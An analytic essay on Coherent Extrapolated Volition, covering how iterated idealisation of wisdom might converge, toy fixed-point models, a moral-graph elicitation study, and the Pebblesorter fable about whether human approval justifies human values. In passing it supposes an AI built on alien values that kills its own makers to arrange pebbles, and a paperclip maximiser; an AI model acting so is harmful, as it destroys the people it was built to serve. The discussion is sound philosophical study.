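In the questions at the end of the 2004 essay, Samantha Atkins suggests that the best volition may belong to a rare individual or small group, and that most people might come to share it once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replies that extrapolation is meant to predict what people would decide once they were wise enough. But an AI can't tell which goal is better, or who is wiser, without consulting somebody's judgement of wisdom. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a made-up word: "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." In the same way, the AI can't use the final judgement of wisdom to find that judgement.

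"Flongy" is an invented word, so no one can work out what a flongier version of herself would be like. The AI would have the same problem with "wiser" if it had to start from the wiser person's own definition. Yudkowsky instead has the AI start by working out what the person would want if she knew more and thought faster. For Nora, the steps would be as follows.

1. Model Nora with more knowledge and faster thinking, and ask this Nora what she counts as wisdom.
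2. Change the model so that Nora is wiser by that definition, and ask her again.
3. Repeat with each new definition until the answer stops changing, keeping track of how far the modelled Nora has moved from the real one.

In programming terms, the AI iterates, working out each result from the one it already has. Recursion without a base case would need its own result before it could produce one. Yudkowsky compares extrapolation to climbing a mountain. The climb has to start in the foothills, with the current self, because the volition at the top can't reach down "like a skyhook" and lift it.

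This is a good answer to the charge that idealisation can't start, because each definition of wisdom depends on an earlier one and the first depends on Nora as she is. For the first step, somebody still has to decide which facts Nora learns first and what separates thinking better from producing excuses more quickly. But the programmers can make those decisions with the judgement they already have.

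Yudkowsky strongly dislikes giving wiser and kinder people more say, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". Extrapolated humanity might choose to do it, but a majority would first have to agree on how to judge wisdom and kindness. He says the AI shouldn't look for people who consider themselves wise. He also opposes programmers writing in their own criteria for choosing leaders, which he calls taking over the world by proxy. Even the best people may not be good enough, he argues, so the AI would have to extrapolate them too, and it might as well extrapolate everyone.

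### What the programmers have to write

The initial dynamic has to include a rule about which parts of a person to extrapolate. Yudkowsky's rule is the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which means that a person's extrapolated volition should reflect only the desires and traits that person would want included. If Fred hates Steve, the AI determines whether Fred wants that hatred included before it determines what kind of AI the extrapolated Fred would want, because the second answer depends on the first.

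Another clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky hopes the initial dynamic will be good enough to answer three increasingly general questions: what procedure for extrapolating volitions people would want, what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, and what code humanity wants to run. The answer to the third might not be a Friendly AI of any kind.

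Yudkowsky wants an initial dynamic that takes no irreversible steps, because the programmers will make mistakes that later rounds need to be able to undo. He rejects extrapolating each individual separately and giving everyone their own wish. He argues that a collective procedure could decide to become an individual one, but separate individuals could not rewrite the rules for how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He also worries about requiring compromise, because people would then have to compromise even on how to end that requirement.

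A collective procedure can also take irreversible steps. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity formed one coherent group, that group might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. To rule this out in advance, the programmers would have to build in their own moral views, which he thinks would defeat the purpose. His preference for a collective start is therefore a judgement about which irreversible mistakes are less likely.

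### Where repeated revision ends

A small mathematical model shows what iteration can and can't achieve. Let w be a number from 0 to 1 that represents a standard of wisdom, here how far a wise person trusts her first reactions over arguments. At 0 she trusts only arguments, and at 1 only her reactions. Let T(w) be the standard somebody would choose after reflecting according to w. If this reflection leaves a standard unchanged, then T(w) = w, and w is called a fixed point of T.

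The table gives the first four rounds for three versions of T, each from two starting points, rounded to two decimal places.

| Procedure | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.9 | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| T(w) = 0.5w + 0.3 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.58, 0.59 | 0.75, 0.68, 0.64, 0.62 | 0.6 from every start |
| T(w) = 3w² − 2w³ | 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.97, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0 from below 0.5, and 1 from above it |
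| T(w) = 1 − w | 0.60, 0.40, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.10, 0.90 | Nowhere, unless it starts at 0.5 |

In the first procedure, a person keeps half of her present standard and adds 0.3, which might reflect evidence about how often first reactions turn out to be right. Solving w = 0.5w + 0.3 gives a fixed point of 0.6. Since T(w) − 0.6 = 0.5(w − 0.6), each round halves the distance to 0.6, and after ten rounds every starting point is within 0.001 of it. If reflection on wisdom worked like this, it wouldn't matter much whose standard she began with.

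The second procedure reinforces whatever a person already leans towards. Someone who trusts her reactions slightly more than arguments uses those reactions to decide how much to trust them, and ends up trusting them more. Setting T(w) = w gives w(2w − 1)(w − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. The one at 0.5 is unstable because each round multiplies a small distance from it by about 1.5. Two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 nearly agree, but after enough reflection the first trusts only arguments, the second trusts only her reactions, and both are satisfied with their final standard.

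In the third procedure, adopting a standard makes the opposite one look wiser. The learner's answer therefore depends on whether it stops after an odd or an even number of rounds, no matter how many it runs.

All three procedures can start, but only the first makes the starting point irrelevant. Convergence can justify starting from anyone's standard only if every start leads to the same fixed point. The existence of a fixed point doesn't guarantee this. All three procedures have one, because small changes in w make only small changes in T(w), and T(w) always stays between 0 and 1, so the graph of T must meet the line T(w) = w somewhere.

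A real standard of wisdom would take many numbers to describe, and CEV allows each round to change T as well as w. Both differences make the simple convergence of the first procedure less likely, though still possible.

Yudkowsky suggests that a CEV could survey possible starting procedures and where they lead, to see whether one clearly stands out in the opinion of humane philosophers. If there are several endpoints, each best by its own criterion, he writes, "okay. Whatever", provided that people end up in a "Nice Place to Live", and he points out that a bird singing at the programmers' window might also change the course of history.

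This answer is reasonable if all the endpoints are good, just as someone who could live happily in any of a dozen cities needn't find out which is best. But the second procedure ends at opposite extremes, and people at one extreme might not call the other a nice place. The bird is also a poor comparison, because it doesn't choose what the programmers will do. The programmers could choose a starting standard because they notice that it leads somewhere they like.

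Yudkowsky limits how much choosing the programmers can do. They may try a few plausible definitions of "want", but they must look only for coherence and accept the first definition that is good enough. In his example, the procedure can vary how far it extrapolates and can try two orders of evaluation. If neither order works, its output is that humanity doesn't want anything. He would allow the programmers about three attempts overall, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). That figure covers only their choice among finished candidates and leaves out their influence over which candidates they wrote, which is probably much larger.

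### When the forecast changes the future

Iteration removes the circularity from the definition of wisdom, but another loop remains. The AI looks ahead to protect what people will come to value, yet its own actions help determine what they will value. Yudkowsky was still looking for an order of evaluation for this loop.

Suppose the AI tries to predict whether people in fifty years will want cars in their cities. If it removes the cars, children will grow up playing in the streets and will want to keep them clear. People will build their lives around driving if it leaves the cars, and they will want the cars to stay. Either prediction comes true if the AI acts on it, so the AI can't use these predictions to decide which to choose.

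Other forecasts make themselves false. Yudkowsky describes somebody who wouldn't want a banana tomorrow if he got one, but who would complain indignantly if he didn't. If an AI predicts that he will want one, it gives him one, and the prediction is false. If it predicts that he won't, it gives him none, and that prediction is false too. The question has only two answers, so the AI can't compromise at 0.5. Yudkowsky calls such a wish muddled and gives it less weight. That is sensible for a banana, but it would be harder to accept if the wish were for independence from the AI.

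The AI could avoid the circularity by predicting how people would develop if it did nothing. It would then have a definite question to answer, but about people who will never exist. Those people might have no view on a world that contains a superintelligence, and the people who live in that world might disagree with them.

### A standard that approves of itself

Somebody has to choose T, the procedure for reflection. If the learner takes it from people as they are now, reflection starts by trusting only their present ideas about how to reflect, and those ideas may be poor. Someone who has always believed that doubt is a sin would choose a procedure that leaves out doubt. If the learner takes T from people as they would be after reflection, it already needs T to find out what those people would be like. It could accept any T that its own results endorse, but that is a very weak test, because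 a cult that breaks down its recruits usually produces members who think the breaking down did them good.

*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* warns about processes that stop once they approve of themselves. It traces part of the danger to the stopping rule, which doesn't refer back to the moral intuitions the process began with. In a long process, an early error can also make an enormous difference to the outcome. People exploring a possible future might become so enamoured of it that they override their objections to it.

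The essay lists four kinds of remedy. Designers can reduce errors in the extrapolation, specify most of the right values in advance, keep the result close to the starting point, or learn what bad endpoints look like and steer away from them. Specifying the values in advance would give up on CEV, whose purpose is to avoid having programmers do that.

One reader proposed that a morality should never become less complex as it becomes more consistent, so that a process couldn't resolve conflicts between values by dropping some of them. Another replied that someone who stops applying separate rules to one race has made their morality simpler, and most people would call that progress. The proposal would therefore block some improvements as well as the loss of values worth keeping. To tell them apart, the designers would have to know which simplifications are wise.

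Yudkowsky's measure of distance amounts to the third remedy. In his example, far-future selves have an 80 per cent chance of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this probably justifies stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but may not justify filling their lives with cheesecake. Distant selves can veto things much more easily than they can demand them, so a standard that has gone badly wrong over many rounds can force less on people, though it might still block something valuable. Someone also has to decide how quickly influence should fall with distance, and cautious people would decide differently from adventurous ones.

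### Why consult an improved self at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks how those who think people's responses make things valuable can justify idealisation. It makes sense to ask someone with good eyesight and a reliable watch for the time, since her answer is more likely to match the actual time. But if something is valuable only because an idealised person would want it, there is no further fact for her wants to match. We then need some other reason to prefer her wants to the actual person's.

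Learning where the diamond is changes only how Fred tries to get it, so his case poses no difficulty. Enoch's question is harder to answer when idealisation changes what a person ultimately wants. CEV's best reply is that people treat many of their own wishes as provisional. They ask friends whether they are being unfair, wait until they have calmed down, and hope to see a problem more clearly next week. Someone who wants better-informed wishes to overrule their present ones has their own reason to accept idealisation.

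Some people don't want to be better informed. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond he wants might be in box B, and refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would be bewildered and indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition muddled. That seems right in this case, because Fred's later reaction counts against his refusal. Someone who rejected further information and never regretted it would be a harder case, because informing him anyway in the extrapolation would apply the programmers' standard instead of his.

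David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) criticised theories on which your good is what you would want for yourself if you had full information. Sobel argues that no single judge could know what all your possible lives would be like from the inside. To compare life as a shepherd with life as a surgeon, the judge would have to experience both. But a shepherd may never have known any other life, and someone who remembers being a surgeon can't experience life that way. The judge could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it isn't obvious why anyone should trust her judgment after that. Rosati asks whether a person changed enough to absorb all this information would still be an authority on what is good for you.

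These arguments are stronger against Yudkowsky's later Arbital version, where people know everything the AI knows, than against the 2004 version. In 2004 he guessed that CEV should provide "emergency first aid" to civilisation and leave most of the future to people's own decisions. The AI would look for actions that are acceptable across the range of ways people might develop, instead of finding the best life for each person. It could conclude that a shepherd and a surgeon both want to avoid dying in a plague, even if no single judge had lived both lives.

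Yudkowsky also denies that a CEV has any moral authority, and says he would have no obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He doesn't want it to argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might stop doing philosophy for themselves. He warns that they could someday consult their extrapolated volition and learn that they have no way of answering questions except by consulting it. This would be a practical vicious circle, since the AI would be trying to predict the outcome of thinking that nobody does any more. He avoids it by treating CEV as a prediction of people's thinking and not a replacement for it. However, an AI that acts on its predictions has power over people whether or not they think it has authority.

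### The order of the arguments

Nora might read two memoirs, one by a satirist and one by a politician whom the satirist ruined. If she reads the satirist's first, she finds the politician thin-skinned, but in the other order she finds the satirist a bully. She may learn the same facts either way and still reach a different verdict on cruel jokes. Her verdict could even depend on whether she had slept badly before opening the first book. Both versions of Nora fit the description "knew more", so the learner can't use it to decide which to follow.

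A fourth procedure, T(w) = 4w(1 − w), shows how sensitive a revision can be to its starting point. Starting from 0.3 it gives 0.84, 0.54 and 0.99, and starting from 0.301 it gives 0.84, 0.53 and 1.00. The values are still close after three rounds, but by the eighth they are 0.45 and 0.72. Any error in measuring Nora's present standard would soon make the learner's forecast worthless.

Yudkowsky thinks a whole population might be easier to forecast than one person. He imagines an AI that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated humanity would agree on some proposition. The fourth procedure is similar. Predicting where a particular starting value will lead after fifty rounds requires extreme precision, but over a long run almost every starting value produces results that are below 0.5 half the time.

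Relying on agreement among the modelled people works only if the disturbances differ from person to person. The AI would decide the order in which these people meet arguments, and if it had everyone read the satirist first, it would push them all the same way. It would then find strong agreement that its own choice of order had produced. The AI could test for this by varying the order and acting only on conclusions that survive, but that would leave it with fewer conclusions to act on.

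Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect that some agreement would survive extrapolation. He argues that many disagreements rest on factual errors, bad reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel, since Israelis and Palestinians, or Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, want opposite things. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. But a large majority can share a hatred of a small minority, and two people who love everyone can disagree about what would help them. Yudkowsky's reasons are grounds for hope, but they aren't evidence that the extrapolation would converge.

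If extrapolation doesn't converge, anyone who uses it to define "right" has a problem. Yudkowsky writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, "and call it the right answer". If there is no such reply, "the right answer" seems to refer to nothing. Yet it would surely still be right to pull a drowning child out of a pond, and a definition of "right" should not make us less able to say so.

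Defenders of CEV as a goal for an AI have a good reply. An AI that finds no coherent answer shuts down or leaves the matter open, and people go on using the judgement they have. That reply is not enough to defend CEV as an account of what "right" means. A defender could add that "right" is definite wherever most reasonable extrapolations agree, as they presumably do about the child, and indefinite elsewhere, much as some heads are clearly bald and others are borderline.

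### What has to be in the model

Extrapolation also assumes that the learner's model contains whatever enables a person to grow wiser. A thermostat with a better map of the house would control the temperature more accurately, but it still wouldn't be able to question whether temperature was what mattered. Nora can question her ends, but a model that only predicts which jokes make her laugh might leave out this ability and still be extremely accurate. Extending it to a million more jokes would predict what Nora would laugh at as she is now, not what she would come to think of her laughter. CEV's builders would need to work out what the model has to copy, and the 2004 essay says only that it should be as detailed as necessary.

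They also need to decide which of the wiser Nora's responses to follow. Her dreams and her laugh might differ as well as her wishes, but wishes are the obvious choice because they are about what should happen. Even so, a wish can be idle or half-hearted, and the AI would need to know which ones she endorses.

The modelled Nora will also learn only what her modelled world can teach her. If physicians who believed in the four humours had designed that world, a Nora who "knew more" might have learned more false medicine. The AI can avoid this error by testing its own knowledge against observation, as it would to find out which box holds the diamond. It is less clear what it could test a lesson in kindness against. If the builders think suffering makes people wise, they may construct a world in which it does, and the extrapolated people will report their suffering was worthwhile.

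### Asking 500 Americans

People can also compare standards of wisdom without having an AI imagine wiser people. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested one such method, moral graph elicitation, with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three requests. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and a user who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used.

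A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to when answering. If a participant gave a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made or people they admired. The interview ended with a card describing one value as a list of things to pay attention to, and 97 per cent of participants reached this stage.

Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This might be because the first clarifies what was important about the second, or because it balances the second against other concerns. For instance, participants thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

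To collect these judgements, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow, or edge, from the first value to the second. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 edges. The median participant finished in 15 minutes.

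The graph contained only one small cycle. Anyone who follows the arrows around a cycle becomes "wiser" at each step but ends up where they began, as in the third procedure in the table. The presence of just one cycle is some evidence that people's comparisons of wisdom are consistent with each other, even on subjects as divisive as abortion. But the graph is sparse, with 100 edges among 85 values, and people never compared most pairs of values.

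The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Its definition is circular but works: a page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it. In a common version, each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and its own score is 0.15 plus 0.85 times what it receives from pages linking to it. Suppose people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, so that A links to B and B links to C. A scores 0.15, B scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.28, and C scores about 0.39. C scores higher than B, although each has one incoming link, because C's link comes from B, which has a link from A. If two values link only to each other, each scores x, where x = 0.15 + 0.85x, and the only solution is 1. As in the table's first procedure, repeating the calculation leads to the same scores from any starting scores. The researchers found one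 cycle among the values and left out its links.

The scores are therefore definite, but no more reliable than the comparisons behind them. In a follow-up survey, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process. When they saw where their own value had ended up, next to one that others judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89 per cent thought its position fair. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants.

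Relevant experience also seemed to influence the result without anyone selecting experts. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations was "informed autonomy", which appeared in 22 per cent of them. As more people took part, this value rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This shows that the method can pick up experience, but one value on one topic can't show that it usually does. The result still suggests a way round Yudkowsky's worry about disenfranchisement, because the process ranks values and gives no participant extra votes for being wise.

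The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some participants may have agreed because the story was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias from the model. Showing other participants equally well-written stories about the reverse change would reveal how much of the agreement depends on the writing.

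Klingefjord and colleagues present the moral graph as an alternative to CEV, which they criticise for treating people as black boxes and guessing their wishes from behaviour. That description doesn't fit the 2004 essay very well, since Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look inside people's minds. But the moral graph is easier to check, because anyone can look up an edge and see which change of values people endorsed. It would be very hard to check why an extrapolated Nora had changed her view of cruel jokes.

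The graph records what one sample of Americans judged wiser at one time, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that it may do badly in situations where no human has yet become wise. They hope that a superintelligent AI could add new values and edges, and that people could judge each proposed step as they judged the stories. When the paper appeared, they were training a model on a larger graph and didn't yet know whether users would prefer it. If people approved every step an AI proposed, they would be progressing gradually from their present judgment, as Yudkowsky intended. But a series of steps that each look wise could still lead to a standard that the people who took the first step would reject.

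## Whether human approval can justify human values

Suppose people approve of every change that extrapolation makes to their standards, the standards settle, and everyone welcomes the resulting future, which is full of love and humor. Someone could still ask whether that future is good or only the kind that creatures like us approve of. Goetz raised this doubt in 2008, using imaginary creatures from one of Yudkowsky's stories.

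### Correct heaps

The Pebblesorters are creatures in Yudkowsky's 2008 fable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* who care only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Their philosophers hold that sorting pebbles is the only justified reason to eat or mate. No Pebblesorter can say what makes a heap correct, but they approve of heaps of 7, 13, 23 and 29 and reject heaps of 8 and 9. Readers may work out that the correct sizes are prime numbers.

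The Pebblesorters even make something like moral progress. Three thousand years ago their leader Biko built a heap of 91 pebbles, and his admirers copied it. Over the centuries educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was wrong, and they scattered all these heaps, including Biko's original. By their own standard they were correcting a mistake, because 91 is 7 × 13. A later war over heaps of 1,957 ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, showing the factors of 1,957. Even his own country, which had favoured heaps of that size, reluctantly agreed to stop building them.

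Most Pebblesorters expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to recognize immediately which heaps are correct. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who commented on Yudkowsky's posts, asked what would happen if they built an AI to carry out their own CEV. He suspected that the AI would still sort pebbles, which he thought might mean that CEV could go badly wrong.

In *Mirrors and Paintings*, Yudkowsky agrees that the AI would sort pebbles, wiping out the Pebblesorters and arranging the universe into prime-numbered heaps. He thinks this would be wrong, but that the procedure would have worked as designed. Nothing in a Pebblesorter's mind could grow into a concern for life or happiness, however long she thought. Her AI could do what is right only if it had information about what is right, and nobody on her planet has any. Yudkowsky compares CEV to a mirror, which can show a better apple than a shaky hand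 could paint, but only if there is an apple in front of it.

Yudkowsky thinks CEV is worth running on people because human minds contain the seeds of what is right. A Pebblesorter who understood his argument could likewise argue for running it on her own species, because their minds contain the seeds of what makes a heap correct.

### What approval is evidence of

Goetz's doubt amounts to the following argument.

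1. Any mind with stable values approves of those values when it judges by them.
2. If a set of values would win its holder's approval whatever it contained, that approval is no evidence that the values are right.
3. People who praise a future for its love and humour are judging human values by human values.
4. So their praise is no evidence that the future is right.

The second premise follows from how evidence works. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose someone gives human values a 30 per cent chance of being right before hearing what people think of them. If people would certainly approve either way, their approval leaves the figure at 30 per cent. But if people who scrutinised their values had a 90 per cent chance of approving of right ones and only a 60 per cent chance of approving of wrong ones, their approval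 would raise the figure to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39 per cent. How strongly approval supports a mind's values therefore depends on how easily that mind can come to disapprove of them.

Minds can reject their own values. Fred hopes to lose his hatred of Steve, and the Pebblesorters turned against 91. Dale and Saad (2024) note in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that plausible moral views need not recommend themselves in all circumstances. A utilitarian, for example, might conclude that people would do more good if they never thought like utilitarians. The word "stable" in the first premise excludes every mind that rejects its own values. This makes the premise true almost by definition, but leaves open whether human values are stable.

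However, this kind of scrutiny can rule out a value only if it conflicts with something else its holder cares about. The Pebblesorters' love of prime heaps doesn't conflict with anything else they want, so it passes easily. Passing shows that a set of values is coherent, but coherent values can still be worthless.

Human approval is less automatic than the third premise suggests. Plato didn't want the guardians of his ideal city to be too fond of laughter, and the Rule of St Benedict warns monks against it. Humour has survived their criticism. Yet Plato and Benedict were testing it against self-control and humility, which are also human values.

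Defenders of CEV can accept the whole argument because they don't have to offer approval as evidence. People asked why it is right to pull a drowning child out of a pond say that otherwise she will die. They don't say that human brains approve of rescues, which Yudkowsky agrees would not be a moral argument. A Pebblesorter likewise defends a heap of 13 by pointing to the heap. But the child's death moves people and not Pebblesorters, and nothing so far shows that people, rather than Pebblesorters, are responding to the right thing.

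### A goal without moral authority

One way to avoid the problem is to claim only that CEV gives an AI the definite goal it needs. A goal can be definite without being justified. Yudkowsky claimed no moral authority for CEV in 2004, so he could grant Goetz's argument and still have a specification, which is enough to refute the conclusion that CEV specifies nothing.

People deciding whether to switch the AI on need more than human approval. They need a reason to run CEV, and to run it on humanity in particular. Yudkowsky says that nobody has a duty to run CEV on every planet that has minds to extrapolate, and that running it is right only where those minds contain the seeds of rightness. He makes that judgement before the AI starts, using his own human standards.

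The builders could try to justify their choice to the people who will have to live with it. Arbital describes a programmer who reasons that any choice she makes will be her own and therefore equally selfish, so she might as well declare herself God-Emperor of Earth. The reply is that this would make her a jerk, and that she should look for the least jerkish option. Extrapolating everyone's volition is a plausible candidate, and people can recognise it as fair. A justification addressed to people can rely on standards they share, so it doesn't fail just because a Pebblesorter would ignore it. It would be a poor justification, though, if the AI's actions also affected Pebblesorters, for example by taking their pebbles.

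In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people should treat agents with different values. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. Carlsmith thinks people differ from Clippy in more than what they want to make, because human ethics gives some weight to what others want. He imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their own money on making paperclips, and he thinks a liberal society should probably allow this. He wants people to be the sort of agents that aliens wouldn't fear if they learned they were about to create us.

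Self-approval doesn't help anyone pass that test. The Pebblesorters' AI would fail it, since it would kill even its makers to make more heaps. So people have a reason to think themselves better than Pebblesorters, and this reason doesn't depend on liking love or jokes. But people care about the test because they value being good neighbours, and a Pebblesorter would see no point in it.

### Where justification runs out

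Any defense of a framework of ideas has to come from inside that framework, and this applies to far more than morality. Goetz thought that no such defense could succeed, which would mean that no framework can be defended.

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky considers why people expect the future to resemble the past. The obvious reason is that this expectation has been right before, but that only supports it for someone who already expects the future to resemble the past. He imagines beings who expect the opposite, and who take their method's constant failure as a sign that it is about to succeed. Yudkowsky concludes that people can only examine their thinking with the minds they have. He regards this as different from assuming the conclusion, because a mind that searches for its own flaws may find some.

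Roderick Chisholm called a similar difficulty the problem of the criterion. We seem to need a criterion to pick out cases of knowledge, but we also seem to need cases to test a criterion before choosing it. We can begin with cases, begin with a criterion, or give up. Chisholm began with cases and admitted that this begged the question. Supporters of CEV do much the same when they start from the conviction that a father should care about his daughter and look for a procedure that preserves it.

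A woman might argue that her eyes are reliable because on Monday she seemed to see a cup and there was a cup, on Tuesday she seemed to see a dog and there was a dog, and so on. "My eyes are reliable" isn't among her premises, but she used her eyes to establish every one of them. William Alston called this epistemic circularity, and argued that she could still be justified in believing her conclusion if her eyes are in fact reliable. But a fortune-teller could build the same kind of record for a crystal ball by checking each vision with another look into the ball. If human moral judgement is reliable, people may be justified in relying on it, but they can't find out whether it is reliable by checking whether they approve of it.

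Values are harder to check than eyesight. Someone with faulty eyesight will eventually reach for a cup and miss it. Beings who expect the future to differ from the past will keep making predictions that fail. Nothing similar happens to the Pebblesorters, who can predict eclipses and build nuclear weapons while caring about nothing except heaps of pebbles. So the comparison shows that relying on your own standards doesn't disqualify a judgement, but it doesn't show that moral judgement is as trustworthy as eyesight.

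Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, has the same limitation. You adjust your principles and your judgements about cases until they agree. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making convictions coherent adds no credibility if they had none to begin with, just as a story can be consistent without being true. Most of us would say that our conviction about the drowning child does have some credibility to begin with, but our certainty can't establish this, because a Pebblesorter is just as sure that a heap of 13 pebbles is correct.

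A critic could insist that a moral argument is valid only if it would persuade any mind that made no mistake. Arbital points out that no moral argument meets this condition, because a paperclip maximiser can understand all of them and go on making paperclips. Someone who keeps the condition must conclude that there are no valid moral arguments. But this conclusion wouldn't influence the maximiser either, although the maximiser's indifference was the reason for drawing it.

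### Calling people rotten

Yudkowsky answered the reader who thinks people are rotten by arguing that the nicer standard used to judge them must have come from a human mind. This works well against misanthropes, because they can't condemn people for lacking compassion and also maintain that nothing in people recognises compassion as good.

People can admire a standard they don't live by, but this doesn't guarantee that extrapolation would favor it. A thief may admire honesty all his life and never stop stealing. CEV gives his admiration more weight than his habits only if he wishes he were honest, and some thieves don't. The better standard might also be held by only a few people and lose to other values in everyone else.

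The answer to the misanthrope doesn't address Goetz's doubt, which is about human ideals themselves and not whether people live up to them. A Pebblesorter reformer might complain that his people are rotten because they count carelessly and build great heaps out of vanity. Someone could reply that a Pebblesorter mind conceived the ideal he is judging them by, so his species already has what it needs to build better heaps. He would be right to take comfort from this, but it wouldn't show that the ideal is a good one.

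### Whether "right" already means this

Yudkowsky's more ambitious answer is that the meaning of "right" settles Goetz's question. On Arbital he identifies what is right with the result of extrapolating a person's present way of making decisions, treated as a fixed logical function. He compares this to counting six apples on a table. A brain does the counting but doesn't make it true that there are six, and a pill that made you count seven wouldn't add an apple. Similarly, a pill that made you want to murder twelve-year-olds would only make you interested in a different question, without making murder right.

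On this account, Pebblesorters don't disagree with anyone about what is right. They are asking a different question, which heaps of pebbles are correct, and they answer it fairly well. Human values are better than theirs because "better" refers to a human standard. A Pebblesorter can say just as truthfully that human values are less correct, in its sense of the word.

G. E. Moore's open question argument (1903) challenges all definitions of this kind. If "good" simply meant "what we would want on reflection", it would be silly to ask whether what we would want on reflection is good, just as it is silly to ask whether bachelors are unmarried. But the question seems sensible. Arbital's reply is that two things can be identical without being obviously so. People knew about heat for thousands of years before anyone discovered that it is disordered motion, and the connection between "right" and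 extrapolation may also take a lot of thought to see.

Even if that is correct, the definition might make the claim that CEV is right trivial, depending on what the claim is about.

| Claim | Status if Yudkowsky's definition is correct |
|---|---|
| Whatever a species would want on reflection is right | False, as the Pebblesorters show |
| Whatever I would want on reflection is right | True by definition, so no compliment to my values |
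| Whatever a particular CEV machine does is right | Uncertain, because the machine could make mistakes or combine people's wishes badly |

The definition also ties "right" to one person at one time. If Nora's extrapolated wishes differ from her neighbour's, they may mean different things by the word. A machine that combined everyone's wishes could then do something wrong in Nora's sense but right in her neighbour's. For CEV to be right in everyone's sense, people's extrapolated wishes would have to agree, which no definition can ensure.

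Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons questioned this kind of definition in the early 1990s, using a moral version of Putnam's Twin Earth. Their twins use "right" much as we do, to guide and judge actions, but a different psychology lies behind their use of it. Most philosophers say that "water" refers to different liquids on Putnam's two planets, but Horgan and Timmons think we feel that the moral twins disagree with us about what is right. Yudkowsky could explain this feeling as a clash of plans, since people and Pebblesorters want incompatible things done with the same stones. That explains why the two sides would fight, but it doesn't satisfy someone who, like Goetz, wanted to know which side deserved to win.

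### Asking evolution

Goetz looked for a standard in the forces that produce minds. He thought people could claim to be better than Pebblesorters only if the universe tends to produce creatures with fairly good values, and he believed that it does. He concluded that a species like the Pebblesorters is impossible, because sorting pebbles is futile and they would lose any evolutionary race to creatures whose efforts increased complexity. He thought that if we understood why the universe produces good values, we could use its rules to guide the design of AIs, even if their values ended up very different from ours.

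The claim that Pebblesorters are impossible is doubtful. Yudkowsky suggests in the fable that their passion for heaping pebbles may have begun through runaway sexual selection, which many biologists think gave peacocks their tails. Pebblesorters would also have reason to eat, breed and defend themselves, since doing so would let them build more heaps.

Goetz also had to know which values were good before he could tell whether the universe favours them. He judged evolution by his own standard, counting complexity as a success and warfare, pain and poverty as signs that a society had got stuck. Evolutionary success alone could not have been that standard, since tapeworms have been extremely successful and he would hardly have taken them as a model.

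Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a fuller account of how values evolved but relies on it less to justify them. An animal that dislikes bitterness spits out a poisonous berry, so its sense of taste prevents a mistake that natural selection would otherwise eliminate through the animal's death. Heylighen treats values in general as stand-ins for fitness, organised in layers, with the later ones handling more abstract and distant matters. For moral guidance, though, he turns to accepted norms, Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative and Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Using fitness as the standard would instead suggest correcting our values whenever they fail to serve it. Heylighen also traces selfishness, wars and struggles for dominance to natural selection, and he finds it reassuring that AI systems weren't shaped by the same process.

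In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), Roger Dearnaley proposes replacing CEV with evolutionary psychology. He would tell a learner that "human values" means the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have, and let it study them as a branch of biology. This would give the learner a clear subject and a way to predict when people's instincts misfire. He says he is making no claim about moral truth, and uses "should" to describe how people tend to judge. His proposal therefore competes with CEV as a specification but does not address Goetz's question.

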